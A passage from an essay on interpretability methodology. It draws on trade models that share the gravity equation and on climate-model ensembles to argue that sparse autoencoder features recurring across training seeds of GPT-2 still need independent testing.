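Lisciandra and Korbmacher's own example comes from economics. In David Ricardo's model, countries trade because they have different technologies. In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, countries have the same technologies and trade because they have different amounts of labour and capital. In models of specialization, even identical countries gain from trade, because each can produce a few goods on a large scale. The first two models assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, while models of specialization assume that it more than doubles output.

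Yet economists can derive the same kind of equation from all three. In its simplest form, it resembles Newton's law of gravity:

trade between two countries = constant × (GDP of the first × GDP of the second) / distance

A refined version of the equation also includes each country's access to other markets and raises the cost of trade to some power. In one model, this power reflects how readily buyers replace one country's goods with another's, but in a version of Ricardo's model, it reflects how much productivity varies from good to good. Even so, if the models have the same numbers in the equation, then under certain further assumptions they give the same result for how much countries gain from trade.

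Lisciandra and Korbmacher conclude that contradictory models can share an explanation, even if what they share isn't the core mechanism of any of them. The philosopher Collin Rice has the related idea that a real system may belong to several classes, each made up of systems that behave alike, and that conflicting models may each represent it through a different class. A diagram in Massimi and McCoy's collection illustrates this idea.

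Lisciandra and Korbmacher ask only what the models jointly imply, and leave open whether it is true. The economist Alan Deardorff gives a reason for such caution when he calls it "suspect" to use the gravity equation as a test of any one theory, because it follows from so many.

Dictionaries might likewise share a relation instead of a latent. Two circuits with different parts might both imply that doubling a certain quantity in the input doubles the change in the output. Researchers could rely on this relation without deciding between the circuits, but they couldn't cite its success as evidence for either one.

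### Keeping what recurs

These precedents suggest training dictionaries from many seeds and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and lost little accuracy. But the method can discard real features, such as the true directions in the crowded plane of their artificial data.

It can also keep something false, because the members of an ensemble share assumptions. Suppose every climate model in an ensemble has the same bias b, plus an independent error with a typical size of s. The expected squared error of the average of n models is

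b² + s²/n

Averaging more models reduces only the second term. If b and s are both 1°C, the average of 100 models is still wrong by about 1°C, but the error estimated from the scatter among the models is only 0.1°C.

SAEs that differ only in their seeds share their architecture, training data and loss. In the coloured shapes example, the sparsity penalty would lead every successful run to the combined dictionary. The runs would agree perfectly, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

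One reply is to vary the SAEs' architectures, data and penalties. A latent that recurs across these changes can't result from a quirk of one architecture, dataset or penalty. But as long as all the methods write activation vectors as sparse sums, they may all be biased towards combined latents over separate ones. The trade models are a better ensemble in this respect because they give different basic explanations of why countries trade.

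Another reply is that the SAEs' shared design isn't enough to produce agreement, because almost no latents were stable when GPT-2's parameters were random. But the design could still distort what GPT-2 has learned, since the combined latents for coloured shapes also depend on real structure in the network.

The best reply is to test the recurring latents by a method that doesn't share the SAEs' assumptions. Climate scientists can compare their models with past temperatures and with the physics of carbon dioxide. Interpretability researchers can intervene on the network, for example with the vector that contains blue but no shape. Recurrence across seeds is a good reason to test a latent first, and to doubt claims based on a latent found only once. But recurrence isn't a reason to keep the dictionaries' disagreements, because ensembles are used to find results that don't depend on those disagreements.
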